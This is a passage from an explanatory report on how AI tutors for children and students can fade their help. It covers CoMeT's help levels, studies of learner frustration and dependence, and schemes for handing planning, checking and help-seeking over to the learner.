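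The on-demand interface may not suit the ten-year-old, although it is simple and did well in Georgia. A child who doesn't know what a common denominator is has little to put in an empty answer box. In Wood and Wood's study, among the 20 pupils who knew least at the start, those who made more errors learned less. There was no such link among the pupils who knew more. The correlation among the 20 fits the research on worked examples, and both suggest giving novices more help at the start.

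A tutor can also combine the rules. It could use the mastery estimate to choose which steps to show at the start of a problem, apply Wood's rule if the pupil gets stuck, and let her open or close steps herself at any point. A fixed schedule can be a backstop. For example, if a pupil has opened every step for two weeks, the tutor can set one problem without the steps and tell her teacher how it went.

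The tutor needs a way to bring support back, whichever rule it uses. Knowledge tracing does this automatically. If the pupil with an estimate of 0.93 gets the next problem wrong, her estimate falls to 0.68, and the tutor shows four steps instead of one. After a second error, the estimate falls to 0.33 and the tutor shows eight. The first change is modest because one error may be a slip, while two in a row are more likely to mean that she lacks the skill. A designer who uses Wood's rule can get a similar effect by adding back one level of help at a time, so that a pupil who only copied a number wrongly isn't given a full demonstration.

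After a break, the tutor needs a different response because it has no recent errors to go on. In one of Wood's examples, a six-year-old girl showed a boy how to count on from a ten-pence coin instead of counting it as one, then left him to try. The next day, the researchers gave him various similar tasks to do alone, and he managed them. An AI tutor can do the same by opening the next session with a problem that has no steps showing. If the pupil solves it, the tutor continues without support, but if she doesn't, it should lower its estimate and start from there, whatever it recorded before the break.

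Support should also return when the task changes. A pupil who can add 1/2 and 1/5 without help may need help with every step again for 1/x + 1/y, because working with letters is a new skill. The tutor should start a separate estimate of her skill with letters and keep its existing estimate for fractions, so that it can help her with the algebra without reteaching common denominators.

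## Reducing help in a conversation without driving the learner away

Wood's contingent shift rule depends on a clear success or failure, which a chat tutor often doesn't see. The tutor may ask a pupil what size of piece fits both fractions and get "ok", a pasted line of working or a complaint about homework.

A pupil who is refused an answer can paste the problem into another chatbot and get it in seconds. If the tutor keeps asking until it gets a proper reply, it will annoy pupils who write very little, and some of them will go elsewhere. A rule for reducing help has to keep these pupils without giving in to every unclear reply, because that would give the answer to anyone who types "idk".

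### What learners do when a tutor holds back

In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025) gave university students a chatbot for one week's exercises in a programming course. The chatbot explained ideas but would not write code unless students turned that restriction off by pressing a "See Solution" button. Of the 885 students, 440 pressed it for at least one of the three problems, and 122 pressed it for all three.

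The set-up encouraged students to press the button, so the fact that half the class did may not mean the tutor's strictness drove them away. The course staff demonstrated the button and told students they were welcome to use it. The chatbot had no access to the problem, so students had to describe it, and the first exercise told them to ask for code that the chatbot would refuse to write. Some students pressed the button to check work they had already finished, or out of curiosity. Others said they were short of time or, in a few cases, lazy. The button also kept their requests inside the course's own tool, where researchers could see them.

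The figures for weaker students are more worrying. Students who pressed the button for every problem averaged 66 in the supervised exams, while those who never pressed it averaged 73. Students in the bottom quarter of the course were twice as likely as those in the top quarter to use it every time. One week's exercises can hardly have caused a seven-point gap, so it is more likely that students who were already struggling had a stronger desire for solutions.

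*Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of limiting a tutor's help. The researchers randomly assigned 132 students on a Python course to a tutor that only asked questions or one that gave brief explanations. Neither tutor supplied complete solutions. Some students in each group had a version that could see the problem and their code.

Students gave the question-only tutor that could see their code the lowest rating for helping them finish, 3.53 out of 5, while the other three versions got between 4.12 and 4.27. Perhaps being questioned is especially annoying when the tutor can see the mistake. Seven of its 30 students (23 per cent) also used another chatbot, compared with 9 to 15 per cent in the other groups. Just after the tasks, 48 per cent of this group could fully explain a bug they had fixed, compared with 67 per cent of students whose tutor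 could see the same information but gave explanations.

Only the difference in ratings was statistically significant, so the differences in the figures for other chatbots and for explanations could be due to chance. Still, those figures provide no evidence that students who dislike a question-only tutor at least understand more. Hou and colleagues mention another randomised study in which students also rated a questioning tutor as less helpful and learned no more from it.

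There is less evidence about children. In *When AI only asks*, Westbye and colleagues (2026) studied pupils who gathered ideas for a piece of writing with a chatbot that only asked questions. According to Hou and colleagues' summary, the pupils went from doing the minimum to refusing. A project summary from Oslo Metropolitan University is less bleak, describing some conversations that moved forward, some that changed direction and some that stalled.

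Pupils can also stay in the program and ignore the tutor. *One Click Away* (2026) reports a two-year randomised trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where pupils practised mathematics with Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the non-profit Khan Academy. The researchers had it coach pupils instead of giving answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as pupils gain from Khan Academy's exercises without the tutor. Nearly all the pupils tried it, but the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of the days she practised, and fading help within a conversation can't benefit a pupil who never starts one.

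Questions can work well in the right setting. In the UK trial by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, pupils with the AI tutor did at least as well on the next unit as pupils with a human tutor. Eedi says the AI was told to ask pupils to reflect on their thinking, while the human tutors tended to spot the misconception and fix it quickly. But human supervisors could rewrite the AI's unhelpful questions. They approved 76.4 per cent of its messages with little or no editing, according to Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*.

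A pupil working alone at home has no such supervisor. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods*, a 2026 paper by a university physics teacher, describes a questioning chatbot for a class of about fifteen. It reports that the chatbot was excellent for students who were willing to engage and useless for those who wanted the answer, because an unrestricted model was "two browser tabs away". A designer cannot stop pupils from switching to another model, but can make sure that those who stay get something useful before they run out of patience.

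### How CoMeT decides what help to give

Hou and colleagues built their system, CoMeT, around the distinction between how much of the work a tutor does and how much the learner has to decide before help arrives. Most tutors ignore this distinction. A tutor can vary the two separately, but one that refuses to write code changes both at once.

Under the principle of "preserved metacognitive demand", the learner keeps a roughly constant share of the decisions while the tutor's share of the work varies with her needs. The tutor may write a whole program, but only after asking her about the choices it depends on.

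To apply the principle, designers first list each task's decision points, which are choices that the instructions leave open and the learner has to settle. One of CoMeT's tasks is a program that orders pizza for a group. A pizza has 8 slices and costs $12, the shop does not sell part of a pizza, and the program must say whether the order is within budget. The learner has to decide three things:

- whether to round the number of pizzas up or down
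- whether to compare the budget with the exact figure or with what the group would actually pay
- whether a cost exactly equal to the budget counts as within it.

The tutor has three levels of help for each decision the learner faces. At level 1, it names the decision and points to where the answer lies, for example in a sentence of the task. At level 2, it asks the same question with a hint that narrows it. At level 3, it works through a smaller problem with the same structure and asks the learner to apply the idea to her own problem. After that, it makes this one decision for her, explains its choice and moves on.

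Each time the learner does something, the tutor follows these steps.

1. Cross off any decision that her message or her work has settled.
2. If she made use of the last help, which Hou and colleagues call "take-up", return to level 1.
3. If she asked something with a simple answer, such as how to multiply in Python, answer it and leave the level unchanged.
4. Otherwise, choose the open decision she mentioned, or the next one on the list. Give help at the current level, then raise the level by one.
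5. If all three levels are used up, concede that decision.

If r is the current level of help, the next level is 1 if the learner took up the help, r + 1 if she was given help but did not take it up, and r otherwise. After a success, Wood's rule would lower the help by only one level. CoMeT returns to level 1 because a learner who needed a worked example for rounding may need only a question about the budget. If that is too little, stronger help can follow in the next message.

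The tutor keeps a single count of requests for help and requests to do the work. A learner who has had two hints and then types "just write it" therefore gets the level 3 example. Changing how she asks does not restart the sequence.

Recognising take-up is the hardest part. CoMeT first searches the learner's messages and work for patterns that its designers wrote for each decision. If the patterns are inconclusive, the language model gives a one-word verdict on whether the learner's message resolved the difficulty. If the verdict is also unclear, CoMeT counts a long enough message as take-up.

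### An invented conversation

Suppose a 12-year-old is writing the pizza program for 53 people who will eat 3 slices each. They need 159 slices, or 19.875 pizzas. She hasn't made any of the three decisions and wants the tutor to write the whole program.

| What she does | Take-up? | What the tutor does | Decisions still open | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the whole program | No | Asks how many pizzas to order, and points to the rule about part-pizzas (level 1) | 3 | 2 |
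| Says she doesn't know | No | Asks again, adding that 19 pizzas have only 152 slices (level 2) | 3 | 3 |
| Says to round up | Yes | Asks which number of pizzas the group will pay for (level 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Asks how to multiply in Python | – | Tells her | 2 | 2 |
| Says they pay for 20 whole pizzas | Yes | Asks whether a cost equal to the budget is within it (level 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Says she doesn't care | No | Asks whether $240 is enough to pay a $240 bill (level 2) | 1 | 3 |
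| Tells the tutor to pick | No | Explains that a lift for up to eight people can carry exactly eight, and asks what that means for her budget (level 3) | 1 | Concede |
| Tells the tutor to pick again | No | Says it will count an equal cost as within budget, because the group can pay it, and writes the program | 0 | – |

The girl made two of the three decisions, and the tutor wrote all of the code. A tutor that answers on request would have written the program after her first message and made all three decisions itself. A tutor that only asks questions would have kept asking about the budget until she gave up.

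How good this lesson was depends on what she is meant to do alone. She practised most of the work of deciding what a program must do, but almost none of the work of writing Python. Similarly, if a tutor rewrites 1/2 and 1/3 as sixths as soon as the pupil chooses that denominator, it does a step that her teacher marked "must be done alone". The list of decision points should therefore include every skill the learner must use alone, even one that feels routine.

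The CoMeT paper is also inconsistent on two details that anyone copying the tutor would need to resolve. In the published algorithm, help returns to level 1 only after take-up, so if the learner still gives no useful reply after a concession, the tutor would concede the next decision too, without asking her about it at all. Elsewhere, Hou and colleagues say that the tutor returns to level 1 after a concession, which is the better rule. The paper also describes three attempts before each concession, but some of its printed instructions for the tutor allow only two.

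### What 131 adults did with the three tutors

Each of the 131 adults completed three tasks, one with CoMeT, one with a tutor that answered on request, and one with a tutor that only asked questions, for a total of 393 sessions. All three tutors ran on the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the researchers varied which tutor came first. Most participants were in their early twenties, and about a fifth had never used Python.

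The question-only tutor and CoMeT both gave an answer if a learner said she was giving up or went a set number of rounds without progress.

| | Answered on request | Only asked questions | CoMeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort spent on the approach, out of 5 | 2.95 | 3.27 | 3.28 |
| Frustration, out of 5 | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Learner's messages per session | 5.0 | 14.0 | 16.8 |
| Sessions in which the learner asked the tutor to build something | 51.1% | 23.7% | 50.4% |
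| Sessions in which the tutor put a plan or code into the learner's workspace | 23.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% |
| Lines of code the tutor wrote per session | 15.4 | 4.5 | 25.3 |
| Sessions in which the tutor surrendered the full answer | 59.5% | 16.0% | 6.1% |

These results mostly fit the principle. With CoMeT, learners reported as much effort on the approach as with the question-only tutor, and more than with the answering tutor. But they delegated work to CoMeT as often as to the answering tutor, and CoMeT did more of the delegated work. Learners rated the tasks as about equally complex with all three tutors.

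CoMeT frustrated learners more than the answering tutor did and less than the question-only tutor did. Its advantage over the question-only tutor was modest and depended on how the researchers asked. When learners had to name the most frustrating of the three at the end, 40 chose CoMeT and 40 chose the question-only tutor.

In the last row of the table, CoMeT surrendered the full answer in about one session in sixteen (eight sessions), compared with one in six (21 sessions) for the question-only tutor. But for these two tutors, Hou and colleagues counted a surrender only when the safety valve opened. CoMeT also wrote an average of 0.89 complete programs per session in the chat, about as many as the answering tutor and far more than the question-only tutor's 0.19. So fewer CoMeT users reached the point of giving up, but more than one in sixteen may have received a finished program.

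Some of those surrenders may not have been sincere, because a learner could type "I give up" knowing that it releases the answer. Hou and colleagues could not tell these cases apart from real distress. They suggest that, with CoMeT, answering the question is an easier way for such a learner to get what she wants.

Nobody tested these adults without the tutor afterwards, so the experiment cannot show whether CoMeT made them more independent. Learners said they understood their solutions slightly better with CoMeT than with the question-only tutor, but the physics students at Harvard showed how unreliable that feeling can be. Hou and colleagues recommend a trial over a whole course, with a delayed test taken without the tool.

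The experiment also provides only weak evidence about whether learners leave. The analysis excluded 30 of the 162 participants because they did not finish all three tasks, and anyone a tutor drove away is probably among them. The rest were volunteers paid for completing their sessions, so they had a reason to put up with a tutor that a child at home might close.

### Which replies justify less help

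CoMeT returned to level 1 on 551 occasions, and the researchers examined 515 of them. Only 282 of those came after the learner had answered the tutor's question. Often the learner had instead pasted in a plan or program, said that everything was fine, or asked the tutor to get on with it.

Hou and colleagues then checked whether each reduction held, meaning that the tutor did not later have to make the decision itself.

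| What the learner had just done | Open decisions the tutor later made itself | Number of open decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Said it was fine | 20.4% | 49 |
| Pasted a plan or program | 25.9% | 332 |
| Explained her thinking | 30.3% | 669 |
| Asked the tutor to build | 33.7% | 86 |
| Wrote about a different decision | 65.0% | 20 |

A full explanation from the learner was no safer a sign than a short reply, and relevance mattered more than length. The tutor later conceded 28.8 per cent of the open decisions when the learner's message concerned the decision it was helping with, compared with 40.3 per cent when the message was about something else. That gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22 percentage points, and the 65 per cent in the last row is based on only 20 decisions.

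A tutor should check what a reply is about before considering how long it is. If the tutor asks what size of piece fits both fractions, an answer of "6" is a better reason to reduce help than four sentences about adding the numerators. CoMeT wrongly counts a long message as take-up, as the researchers acknowledge.

Their measure has a weakness, because a learner who says "it's fine" and moves on gives the tutor little reason to concede anything, whether or not she understood. This may be why such replies look safe. A tutor can say less after a short, relevant reply, but it shouldn't raise its estimate of her mastery until she has solved a problem alone.

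### When struggle teaches and when it only frustrates

A tutor that asks before it helps makes the work harder for a while. That can be worthwhile, as the learning scientist Manu Kapur argues. He distinguishes how well learners do at first from how much they learn in the end. In what he calls "productive failure", a learner tries a problem before being taught the method, gets it wrong, and learns more from the teaching that follows.

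Teaching that follows a learner's attempt has to build on what the learner tried, for example by comparing cases. Suppose a pupil has added 1/2 and 1/3 and got 2/5. The tutor can ask her to use the same method on 1/2 + 1/2. She gets 2/4, which is only a half, although she knows that two halves make a whole. She now has a reason to want another method, and the tutor should teach her one. Asking her to reflect on 2/5 again would prolong her struggle without teaching her how to add fractions.

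This suggests that a tutor should hold back only when the pupil knows enough to try something, can see if it failed, and will get help while she still cares about the problem. A ten-year-old who doesn't know what a third is can't make a useful attempt, so the tutor should explain thirds first.

Repeating the question becomes less effective each time. In the CoMeT sessions, learners took up the first level of help 37.0 per cent of the time, the second 27.5 per cent and the third 21.8 per cent. Part of that decline is inevitable, because only learners who are still stuck reach the later levels. But it still supports limiting the number of levels and changing the kind of help as the sequence continues.

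Many tutors change their help very little. Perez, Naga and Naga-Marohombsar (2026), in *Instructional scaffolding in dialogue-based programming tutoring*, analysed 1,255 messages that a tutor sent to university students in 36 sessions. The tutor most often followed one prompt with another, and the researchers found little sign that its help faded.

A trial at a sixth-form college in England shows how this can feel to a student. News Anyway reports that Megan Ennion and colleagues at the University of Cambridge gave mathematics problems to 149 students aged 16 to 18. The problems were deliberately harder than A-level, the exam taken at 18. The researchers randomly assigned each student to a human tutor, an AI tutor (Khanmigo Lite), or a search engine with its AI features switched off. Students worked for two 20-minute rounds.

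| Support | Felt stressed afterwards | Fall in perceived difficulty between rounds, on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutor | 5.8% | 0.39 |
| Khanmigo Lite | 19.2% | 0.16 |
| Web search | 32% | 0.15 |

Both tutors were supposed to hold back answers, so that alone does not explain the difference in stress. Ennion thinks a teacher is better at reading how a student responds to a challenge, including signs of confusion and frustration. The researchers also suspect Khanmigo Lite was worse at finding the idea that was blocking a student. It kept students working without making the problems feel much easier, and by the second round they reported pushing themselves significantly harder than students with a human tutor.

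That extra effort is hard to interpret because it could have led to more learning or gone into unproductive conversations. The human-tutored students attempted the most questions overall, though attempts rose slightly more between rounds in the AI group. The University of Cambridge's *How can we… examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (2025) describes a project to study effort, perseverance, resilience and willingness to take on challenges, which are different from what students could later do alone.

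The trial was also small. If the groups were about equal, roughly three students felt stressed with a human tutor, ten with the AI and 16 with web search. All the participants came from one college and took part in one session. Still, the AI tutor compares more favorably with web search than with a human tutor, and web search is closer to what many teenagers have when they study at home.

### Signs that help is fading badly

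Weaker pupils are the most likely to lose help too early, and a class average can hide this. Suppose a tutor reduces its hints for 30 pupils, who then get an average of 80 per cent of problems right without help. Twenty of them might be getting 95 per cent and the other ten only 50 per cent. To find the ten, a teacher has to look separately at the pupils who knew least at the start.

Weaker pupils need help they can use, and often someone to offer it, since children who know less tend to ask less. Giving them more answers is not the solution. Hou and colleagues cite a study of school pupils learning English in which step-by-step help from a language model raised accuracy during lessons but made weaker pupils dependent on it. Eastwood and colleagues cite another study in which slower, question-based sessions helped students with little prior knowledge the most.

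Schools may also face the opposite problem, in which the AI helps too much. In *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026), only 19.6 per cent of the instructions that schoolteachers wrote for their pupils' AI conversations told the AI not to give direct answers. A teacher should therefore look for signs of too much help as well as too little.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Correction |
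|---|---|---|
| Replies shrink to "idk" while the tutor keeps rewording its question | The tutor repeats one kind of help | Give a hint, then a similar worked case, then settle that one decision |
| The weakest pupils leave problems blank after hints are reduced, though the class average is steady | The rule suits the average pupil and withdraws their help too early | Restore the last help that worked, and reduce it more slowly for them |
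| A struggling pupil stops asking for help | She does not know what to ask | Offer something specific, such as a drawing, without waiting for a request |
| A pupil needs the strongest help on every problem for weeks | She lacks an earlier skill | Teach that skill separately, then return to the task |
| The chat stops halfway and a perfect answer appears soon afterwards | She used another chatbot or asked somebody | Have her redo one step at her desk, and give useful help sooner next time |
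| A pupil asks for the solution just before a deadline | She has run out of time | Show it if official rules on full solutions allow, and set a similar problem the next day |
| A pupil often says "I give up" and then carries on happily with the answer | She has learned which words release it | Concede one decision at a time, and ask her for the next |
| The tutor reduces help after long replies, then has to step in again | It judges length instead of relevance | Check whether the reply concerns the decision in question |
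| Every problem is correct in the chat, but she can't start one alone | The tutor does a step that she was meant to learn | Add that step to the decisions and skills she must handle herself |

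## Handing over planning, checking and the decision to ask for help

After a term with her tutor, a ten-year-old can add 1/2 and 1/5 without a hint. The tutor still picks every problem, marks each answer as soon as she types it and tells her when she has practised enough. One evening the tablet's battery is flat, and she has a page of mixed problems from school. She solves the first three correctly, asks her father whether they are right, and then asks him which to do next.

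A student who no longer needs help with the sums may still need someone else to decide what she studies, judge whether her answers are right, and notice when she should stop or ask for help. Removing hints does not end this dependence, because hints only help her solve problems that someone else has chosen and will mark.

Some programs also hide the information a pupil would need to make these decisions. *Exploring shared control in upper primary school learners* (Kooi, Knoop-van Campen and colleagues, 2025) describes Gynzy, a practice program used in many Dutch schools. Gynzy normally selects problems that the pupil has about a 75 per cent chance of solving. This suits practice, but strong and weak pupils both get about three problems in four right, so neither can tell from their score how much they know. A chat tutor that ends every message by proposing the next step can have a similar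 effect, because a pupil who only replies never has to start anything.

A tutor that withholds answers can still do all the planning and checking. Hou and colleagues cite an experiment that compared an unrestricted assistant with a tutor that could not write code. Compared with having no AI, both raised scores on the programming task, but neither increased learners' knowledge. The experiment did not test whether learners could direct their own study, but it suggests that limiting what a tutor provides is not enough.

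### What adults hand over to chatbots

Yizhou Fan and colleagues popularised the term "metacognitive laziness" for what happens when learners leave this work to AI. AlphaGalileo's *Metacognitive Laziness and Artificial Intelligence*, a research news item, describes it as delegating goal setting, evaluation and the monitoring of one's own understanding. In Fan's experiment, university students worked on an essay, some with ChatGPT. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the study, *Beware of metacognitive laziness*, ChatGPT's feedback improved essay scores but made no significant difference to motivation or to how well students transferred what they had learned.

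The name is harsher than that evidence justifies. A student who lets ChatGPT check her essay may be lazy, or she may reasonably think that it checks better than she does. An experiment on one writing task also cannot show whether she would plan her next essay worse without ChatGPT. Researchers have only recently begun to measure the behaviour directly, and a team in Hong Kong and Australia published a first attempt at a scale in May 2026.

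A study in SAGE Open followed 90 master's students in education. Afisha Daily, a Russian news outlet, reports that they worked in 18 teams of five on group assignments over two semesters, using ChatGPT, DeepSeek and other tools. The researchers examined records of this work to see whether students asked for finished answers or checked and reworked what the AI produced. Over the year, the students as a whole copied less and used AI for harder tasks, such as comparing solutions.

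The share of low achievers' AI use that involved checking and reworking answers fell from 33.2 to 8.9 per cent, while high achievers kept evaluating the answers they got. The researchers think the low achievers gave up control of their own work, either by leaving planning and correction to the AI or by no longer engaging actively.

That is a large fall, but the share could have dropped even if the number of careful exchanges stayed the same. For example, 33 careful exchanges out of 100 in the first semester and 33 out of about 370 in the second would account for the whole drop. These students may also have been busier by the end of the year, or left the checking to stronger teammates. The study had no control group, and the researchers say it does not prove that AI weakened anyone's abilities. Still, the fall is another reason to look at weaker learners separately.

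### Children can learn to regulate their own study

Neither of these studies involved children, who have had less practice at planning and checking but can learn both. In 2008, Charlotte Dignath and Gerhard Büttner pooled studies of self-regulation training in primary and secondary schools. The average gain was 0.69 standard deviations across school results, use of strategies and motivation. The gains were larger when researchers ran the training than when the pupils' usual teachers did, so a school should expect less than the average.

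The benefits can also last. In 2018, Hester de Boer and colleagues analysed studies that tested students just after they were taught metacognitive strategies and again later. The average gain in academic performance was 0.50 standard deviations at the first test and 0.63 at the later one. These programmes taught students how to plan and check, which an AI tutor does not do just by adding "Are you sure?" to its replies.

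### Handing over the plan

Inge Molenaar of Radboud University has developed the most detailed scheme for handing these decisions to children. She calls it hybrid human-AI regulation because the program and the child share the work of regulating the child's learning, and the child's share grows. *Where Learning Analytics and Artificial Intelligence Meet* (Molenaar, 2021) sets out four stages.

| Stage | What the program does | What the child does | Purpose of her progress screen |
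|---|---|---|---|
| AI regulation | Monitors her work and makes the decisions | Knows that the program is doing this | To make her aware of it |
| Co-regulation | Monitors her work and makes the decisions | Learns how the program monitors her | To demonstrate monitoring and control |
| Shared regulation | Monitors her work and proposes decisions | Learns to carry decisions out | To support her as she does so |
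| Self-regulation | Observes | Makes decisions without prompting | To reflect her own choices back to her |

In the first two stages, the child makes no decisions but sees how the program makes them, much like a worked example for planning. In a chat, the tutor might say that today's goal is to add thirds and quarters because she got two of those sums wrong on Tuesday. The reason matters more than the goal because she can use the same reasoning next week. After that, the tutor offers her a choice between two sensible goals, and finally it asks for her own plan before commenting.

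Kooi and colleagues studied the choice stage with 98 Dutch pupils, aged about 11, in four mathematics lessons. Before practising, pupils dragged a flag along a scale to show the level they wanted to reach. They could then switch between easy, medium and hard problems, which gave them about an 85, 75 or 65 per cent chance of success. A screen showed their progress towards the flag and how their choices had affected that progress.

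| How pupils used the choice | Number of pupils |
|---|---|
| Never changed the difficulty | 17 |
| Made a few changes, mostly to hard | 13 |
| Made some changes, mostly to easy | 30 |
| Changed often, across all three levels | 38 |

Most of the choices were sensible. The pupils who mostly chose easy problems were weaker at mathematics than those who mostly chose hard ones, so they were not simply avoiding work. All four groups improved by similar amounts. But every pupil had the choice, so the study cannot show whether choosing helped them learn more than having the program choose for them.

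Pupils who mostly chose easy problems got fewer right than expected at that setting, perhaps because they made less effort or lacked an earlier skill. A tutor that sees this should check the earlier skill before offering even easier problems. The 17 pupils who changed nothing may have been happy with medium problems or may have forgotten that they had a choice. A tutor can find out which by asking each pupil to pick a level, with "keep it the same" as an option.

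The program also has to determine when a child is ready for the next stage. In an earlier study of 95 pupils in grade 5, Molenaar and her colleagues estimated, after each problem, how likely it was that the pupil had just learned the skill. In 45 per cent of the 265 resulting curves, the estimate peaked once, early on, and pupils with this pattern learned efficiently. Another 17 per cent had several separate peaks, as if the pupil kept learning the skill and losing it, and these pupils did poorly on new kinds of problem. Molenaar suggests reducing outside control for pupils whose curves settle early and giving more support to those with separate peaks. The method uses only a pupil's answers to infer how well she manages her practice, so a hard topic could look like poor planning.

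There is still little evidence that the scheme works. In a trial with 92 fifth-grade pupils, the 60 who had personal progress screens answered more accurately than the other 32 and did better on a transfer test, but they did not complete more problems. The pupils came from only five classes, so differences between teachers may have contributed. *Hybrid Human-AI Regulation*, a project report on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, covers the work up to July 2025. Children at the co-regulation stage were solving more problems and getting more of them right, but the effects on learning were "not yet conclusive". Molenaar's team was still preparing the first and last stages, and the long-term studies of whether children regulate their later learning better were still to come.

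### Handing over the checking

A pupil who sees a tick or a cross after every sum has little reason to check her own work. She can type 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3 and find out a second later that it is wrong. The simplest change is for the tutor to ask whether she is sure of her answer before marking it. She can then use the mark to check her judgement as well as her arithmetic.

She also needs ways to check her answers, because a pupil who relies on feeling alone tends to be sure of whatever came easily. When adding fractions, she can compare the answer with a half, subtract one of the fractions from it to see if the other remains, or draw the sum. The tutor demonstrates each method, then names one for her to use, and later lets her choose.

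Once a pupil catches most of her own mistakes, the tutor can mark her work less often. It might wait until she has done three sums, then six, and then a week's work. But if it waits too long, a pupil who adds the denominators when adding fractions could practise that error 20 times before anyone tells her. The tutor should therefore still step in when it sees the same mistake three times.

Describing how well a pupil checks her own work takes two numbers, the share of her errors she catches and the share of her correct answers she doubts. Suppose she solves 12 problems and gets four wrong. If she marks four answers as doubtful and three of those are wrong, she has caught three of her four errors and doubted one of her eight correct answers. The second number matters because a pupil who doubts every answer also catches every error, but she still needs somebody to tell her which answers are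 right.

### Handing over the decision to ask for help

A tutor that gives hints only on request leaves the timing to the student, who may abuse the hints or refuse them. Ido Roll, Vincent Aleven and two colleagues built the Help Tutor, which treated these habits as errors that a program can correct. It worked alongside a commercial geometry program, assessed how students used the hints, and gave immediate feedback. For example, if a student asked for one hint after another without reading them, it could advise her to slow down and try the step.

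In *Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, Roll, Aleven and colleagues set separate goals for help-seeking and for learning the subject, both during the support and afterwards. Their 2011 paper, *Improving students' help-seeking skills using metacognitive feedback in an intelligent tutoring system*, reports two studies. In the first, with 58 students, those with the Help Tutor sought help better while they learned geometry. The second, with 67 students, added lessons on help-seeking and practice at self-assessment to the Help Tutor. A 2007 paper on this three-part package reported less encouraging results.

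| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Use of help while the Help Tutor was on | Improved in both studies |
| Use of help on new topics in the following month, with the support off | Improved |
| Knowledge of what good help-seeking is | Improved |
| Use of help in a test on paper | No improvement |
| Learning of geometry | No improvement |

Students kept some better habits for a month after the feedback stopped, which is rare evidence of transfer of responsibility. But the habits did not appear in their work on paper, so they may have depended partly on the program's hint button. Learning not to rush through hints on a screen does not necessarily teach students when to ask for help in class.

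The geometry result is a reason not to promise higher marks. The feedback may have drawn students' attention away from the problem, or better habits may need longer to raise marks. LearnLab's *Roll help seeking principle* quotes the researchers' other suggestion that students may already know how to seek help well but prefer a correct answer now to a benefit later. If so, more lessons on help-seeking will do little, and the tutor has to make a good request nearly as quick as a bad one. A pupil who writes "I got sixths but don't know what to do with the 1" should get a useful reply at once.

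With younger pupils, the handover can start at an earlier step, where the tutor offers a hint and explains why, for example because the pupil has made the same mistake twice. Later the tutor asks whether she wants a hint, and after that it waits for her to ask. When she does, it can ask what she has tried, as long as it accepts "I don't know where to start" as an answer. Children who know less are less likely to ask for help, so the tutor should move to waiting only after it has seen the pupil ask for help when she needed it.

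### What happens when the prompts stop

All of these handovers use prompts, and a child might come to depend on the prompts too, which would leave her with self-control but not self-regulation. Woollaston and colleagues warn that an AI which manages too much of a pupil's reflection could leave her permanently dependent on it for that skill. They also expect pupils to type shallow answers to get past the prompts. A pupil who has only learned to write "I checked it" after every sum has not learned to check her work.

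MetaTutor, a program that teaches college students about the human circulatory system, is the best place to test this worry. *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor* (Azevedo, Bouchet and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than ten years of work on it. Students can explore 48 illustrated pages, and four animated characters help them regulate their reading. Gavin introduces the task, Pam helps with setting goals, Mary prompts students to monitor their understanding, and Sam suggests strategies such as taking notes or summarising.

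The prompts follow rules. A character may ask a student to judge whether a page is useful if four conditions hold:

- She has spent longer than average on the page.
- The page is relevant to her current goal.
- She has not already made a set number of such judgements for that goal.
- She has not yet judged this page.

Even then, the prompt appears only with a certain probability, which the program can lower during the session. The probability falls when she responds well to a prompt, and falls faster when she makes the judgement without one. With invented numbers, it might start at 80 per cent and drop by 10 points for each good response and 20 for each unprompted judgement. After three good responses and two unprompted judgements, it would be 10 per cent. This is a good model for a chat tutor because it rewards the pupil with fewer interruptions for doing what she should learn to do alone.

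Prompts helped college students learn when they came with feedback. *Are There Benefits of Using Multiple Pedagogical Agents* reports that, among 165 college students, those who received prompts and feedback gained more knowledge than a control group. In *The effectiveness of pedagogical agents' prompting and feedback*, a smaller experiment with 69 undergraduates, prompts with feedback led to more efficient learning than prompts alone or no prompts. A tutor that asks a pupil to reflect should therefore respond to what she says, which also makes it harder for her to get past the question with an empty answer.

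Bouchet, Harley and Azevedo (2016), in *Can Adaptive Pedagogical Agents' Prompting Strategies Improve Students' Learning and Self-Regulation?*, looked at what students did once the prompts had faded. They compared three versions of MetaTutor in a study of 116 participants. The first version's prompts did not adapt. The second prompted students frequently at first, then faded the prompts as students regulated their own learning. The third did the same, but could increase the prompts again if students regulated their learning badly.

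Frequent prompts that faded left students using more of these strategies afterwards, whereas dependence on the prompts would have left them using fewer. Increasing the prompts again after poor work gave no further advantage, perhaps because a student who has ignored a question several times needs a demonstration instead. Participants found the program as useful as before, although a preliminary analysis had suggested that frequent prompting made students less satisfied.

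The result may not apply to children. College students have had years of practice at planning and checking, so the prompts may have reminded them of skills they already had. The comparison also covers only what they did later in the program, not how they studied the following week. MetaTutor also keeps a menu of strategies on the screen, which is a form of support. A student who chooses "summarise" from the menu makes a decision, but she doesn't have to remember that summarising is possible.

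In a longer test, the habits pupils learned with the Help Tutor lasted through a month without feedback, and de Boer's analysis suggests that gains from teaching such strategies usually last. Recent research on AI tutors adds little. Melanou and Beege, for example, never removed their guidance on reflecting during their experiment. The evidence so far suggests that pupils are less likely to depend on prompts to reflect if the prompts start out frequent, come with feedback and then disappear. If a prompt appears in the same words after every problem all year, pupils have no chance to manage without it.

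### Eight weeks with a ten-year-old

The girl whose tablet ran out of battery can already add most fractions, so her teacher and parents decide she should work on planning, checking and knowing when to ask for help. She has three sessions a week of about 20 minutes. Her teacher still chooses the topic, and the tutor hands the other decisions over to her in steps. The timetable follows the order of Molenaar's stages, but its pace is a guess, and a teacher should adjust it.

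| Week | Choosing the work | Checking the answers | Asking for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tutor sets a goal and explains why | Tutor marks each sum and shows how to check it | Tutor offers a hint and says what prompted it |
| 2 | Tutor offers two goals, and she picks one | She says "sure" or "unsure" before the tutor marks | Tutor asks whether she wants a hint |
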